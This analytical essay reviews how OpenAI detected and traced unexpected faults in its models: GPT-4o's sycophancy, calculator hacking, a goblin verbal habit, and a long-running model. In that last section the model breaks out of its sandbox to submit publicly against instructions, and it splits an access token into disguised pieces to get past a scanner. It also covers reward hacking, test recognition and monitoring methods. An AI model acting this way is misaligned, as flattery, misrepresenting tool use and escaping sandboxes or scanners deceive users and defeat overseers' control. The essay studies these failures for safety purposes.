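Retraining can begin only after someone notices a fault, and in most experiments so far, researchers had planted the fault or already knew about it. Since 2025, OpenAI has had several unexpected problems with its models and has explained how it handled them, sometimes in detail. Four cases from one company are too few to establish how often checks for such problems succeed, but they can help show whether having a record of the reward helped anyone notice the problem or only helped explain it afterwards.

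### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

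The likely cause was a reward that OpenAI had chosen itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combined several reward signals, and this update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

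This is the clearest example of a known proxy among the four cases. OpenAI could inspect the feedback signal, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. A test that could detect sycophancy would have been easy to write. For example, a user proudly describes a terrible plan, and the tester checks whether the model points out the problems.

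The checks that OpenAI did run mostly gave good results. One was an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users who try the new version with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But these tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had started to reward the same kind of feedback, so the ratings couldn't expose a flaw that they shared with the training reward.

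Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good figures and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday early use had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

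A rollback is a dependable way to remove a new fault because it doesn't require a diagnosis. However, it also removes the update's improvements, and it doesn't prevent faults in the next update. To prevent those, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI missed the sycophancy partly because nobody had written a test for it. *Deployment simulation*, which the company published in June 2026, is supposed to depend less on testers thinking of the right test. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

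1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. An automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. They add any new kinds to the list. AI graders then count how often each listed kind occurs, and these rates become the forecast.
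5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

Only the third step is a search for failures that nobody has named. The auditor must still recognise an answer as misbehaviour, but nobody has to guess which situation will bring it out.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The hypothetical error-hiding model would do most of its damage in the kind of work this sample left out.

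The detection threshold of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000, comes from the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after release. It assumes that the auditor notices any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a different limit, saying that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The limits probably differ because a grader given a description of a behaviour can count it from one or two cases, while an auditor without a description may need several to see a pattern.

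### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

Replayed conversations look much more like ordinary use than most tests do. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to check GPT-5.2's reasoning for metagaming, the reasoning about oversight described earlier.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning contained metagaming |
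|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |
| Four sets of capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved schoolwork or users informally trying out the model.

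This matters for both kinds of goal, because a system that can't recognise a test can't choose to behave well only during tests. But similar rates in the first two rows don't establish that a model could never tell a replay from real use, because the detector judged whether each transcript was a test and wasn't asked to compare replays with real conversations.

For coding agents, the researchers compared simulated sessions with real ones. Replaying an agent's work is risky because an unreleased model with working tools could delete files or leak information, so they had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. When the imitator had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This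 rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

The original session helps less if the new model takes a very different path from the old one. The method is therefore probably weakest when a model gains a new ability, which is also when new kinds of failure seem most likely.

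### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and made similar forecasts in retrospect for earlier models. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. For some categories, they compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. Among the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the usual test in 7.

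However, the method did about as well on the main preregistered measure as a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The researchers also revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

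An outside auditor could get a rough idea of how often a model misbehaves without a company's private data, by replaying public conversations instead. When the researchers did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Calculations presented as searches

*Calculator hacking* is the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. OpenAI traced this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

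The reward proxy was known, in that OpenAI could read and run it, but nobody had spotted the bug. The model did more of what the reward favoured, just as the test-passing model does when its test is faulty.

The researchers say their audit "would have surfaced" the behaviour before release, based on a later simulation of GPT-5.1's release using older conversations. OpenAI's summary says in one place that the method "was able to surface" the fault before release, but uses "would have" elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company first piloted the method before a release in March 2026. GPT-5.1 had come out about four months earlier.

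The result is encouraging, but it is based on one fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues describe it as limited evidence of what the audit can detect. An audit that found a fault the researchers didn't already know about would be more convincing.

By March 2026, there was a grader for the fault, which OpenAI listed in the GPT-5.4 system card as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The fault had occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was a drop to 1.7, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and about three times the GPT-5.2 rate.

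Williams and colleagues think the error came mainly from a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one, which seems plausible for a fault that involves a browser tool. Such a mismatch would be even more serious for a fault that no one had named. At a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, 200,000 simulated answers would contain three or four examples, compared with about 70 at the real rate, and an auditor could easily overlook so few.

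An improving average can also hide a fault like this one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that deception of all kinds fell from 7.7% of production traffic with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. But calculator hacking persisted in GPT-5.2 and became more common in GPT-5.4. OpenAI knew the cause of the original fault and could measure the fault in each new model, but had not eliminated it.

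### Searching through users' reactions

OpenAI has also looked for unknown failures after release by examining how users react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges look for past conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Without being told which failures to expect, the judges then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that could explain the change, and grouped the problems they found into common themes.

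Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The code might have looked reasonable to a reviewer, but the user's reaction showed that it had deleted all their data. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

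The judges also detected differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This suggests the method responds to real differences between models. On a separate test set, GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, which was better than the older o1, so the method may improve as models do.

Checking only the conversations in which users' moods worsen narrows the search but misses many violations, even if violations are twice as common in those conversations. Suppose that moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, the judges would examine 10,000 and could find at most 200 of the 1,100 violations.

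The method is also likely to miss failures that users enjoy or never notice. Users in the A/B test liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. A program written by the error-hider might return a believable zero when a database connection fails, and its user would have no reason to get upset until much later, probably outside the conversation.

### The goblins

OpenAI's most detailed account of tracing an unexpected habit in a model is *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It reports that users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the checks. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

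This did not seem alarming, and the cause remained unknown. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, staff and users noticed an even larger increase, and a new investigation proceeded as follows:

1. The investigators found that the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.
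2. They took answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins and compared them with answers to the same tasks that did not.
3. They compared how the reward signals had scored these answers. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to prefer the ones with creatures, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.
4. They tracked the habit over the course of training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, which suggested that the habit had spread.

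The third step was possible because OpenAI had access to the reward, so investigators could compare the scores it gave to different answers to the same task. This comparison would not have worked if the reward had been correct and the habit had come from a learned goal that happened to accompany it.

This known reward does not fully explain why the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only when that prompt was present, so a model whose only goal was this reward would have had no reason to mention goblins at other times. The spread fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, without necessarily making reward the system's goal. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because developers reused some of the model's own answers as training examples.

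OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its finetuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. GPT-5.5 used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

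The case also shows that an audit's findings depend on how it defines misbehaviour. The automated audit of GPT-5.4 covered real conversations from March 12 to March 26, around the time of the second goblin investigation, and reported no new kind of misalignment. A fondness for goblins hardly counts as misalignment, so the audit was not necessarily wrong. But an unknown learned goal could first appear as a harmless oddity, which an auditor looking only for harm would probably ignore.

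### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes more serious behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access, monitored the model, and saw failures that had not appeared in its pre-release evaluations.

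In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

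In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation server. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

The behaviour alone doesn't show which goal the model learned. A goal of getting a high score could explain why it took the private solutions, but less clearly why it broke out of the sandbox to publish a result. The model may have learned to finish tasks even when that meant breaking through barriers. That would be pursuit of the proxy if the reward favoured such behaviour, and an unknown learned goal otherwise. OpenAI doesn't describe the reward in enough detail to tell which.

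OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. Since each action may look acceptable on its own, it also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It made long sessions easier for users to inspect as well.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and staff judged the missed ones minor. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

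In his newsletter, thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but objected to the repair. He thinks the model broke out of its sandbox because its goals were overriding its instructions, and doubts that it had forgotten them. In his view, the new safeguards mostly catch attempts without changing those goals. He argues that developers can use early failures to find and fix the underlying problem, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they "patch the marginal issue over and over".

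The published results don't settle this disagreement. OpenAI reports that better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, which suggests that the company did more than improve the monitor. But it mainly measured how many bad actions the safeguards caught in familiar situations. To address Mowshowitz's objection, it would need to show that the model attempts fewer such actions in new situations, even when it expects nobody to stop it.

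Mowshowitz also points out that people learned of the escapes largely because the model reported its finished work. If it had also escaped for other reasons, they might not have found out. A system with a reason to hide its goal would probably not tell the user how it was evading a scanner.

### What the reward on file contributed

The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | What OpenAI knew about the reward | Who noticed | When | How it traced the cause | Did the fix hold? |
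|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | It had added users' ratings and knew sycophancy was a risk | Expert testers had doubts; early use made it clear | April 2025, within days of release | By reviewing the changes in the update | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| Calculator hacking | It had the reward on file but had missed a bug | OpenAI's researchers | By December 2025, after release | To the training bug | No, it was still present in GPT-5.4 |
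| Goblins | It had the reward on file but didn't know it favoured creatures | Users and staff | November 2025, after release | By comparing the reward's scores for similar answers | Not in GPT-5.5, which was already in training |
| Long-running model | Not disclosed | Staff, during monitored internal use | Before July 2026 | By studying incidents; no cause in the reward reported | Partly; minor incidents continued |

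In the three cases where the reward is known to have played a part, examining it helped OpenAI diagnose the problem, but there is no sign that anyone first noticed the problem that way. OpenAI found a likely cause of the sycophancy, a bug that caused the calculator hacking and, for the goblins, a signal it could test directly.

Developers who know the reward proxy have chances to find failures like these earlier, even if they don't take them. Training on users' ratings is an obvious reason to test for flattery, and OpenAI had already discussed that risk. An automated search for biases in the Nerdy reward, like the searches of reward models described earlier, might have revealed its preference for creatures before training began. Reading the code for the web-tool reward might have exposed the bug.

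None of the four cases is a clear example of an unknown learned goal that arose from a correct reward. Such goals may be rare in released models, or they may be harder to trace. Investigators traced the goblins to a faulty reward, but if the reward had been sound, they might not have found an explanation.

The table also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, so it is a poor guide to how often developers catch either kind of fault. The undiscovered failures are probably rarer, better hidden or less annoying than the ones people found. In AuditBench, for example, the agent often failed to find behaviours that appeared only in particular settings.
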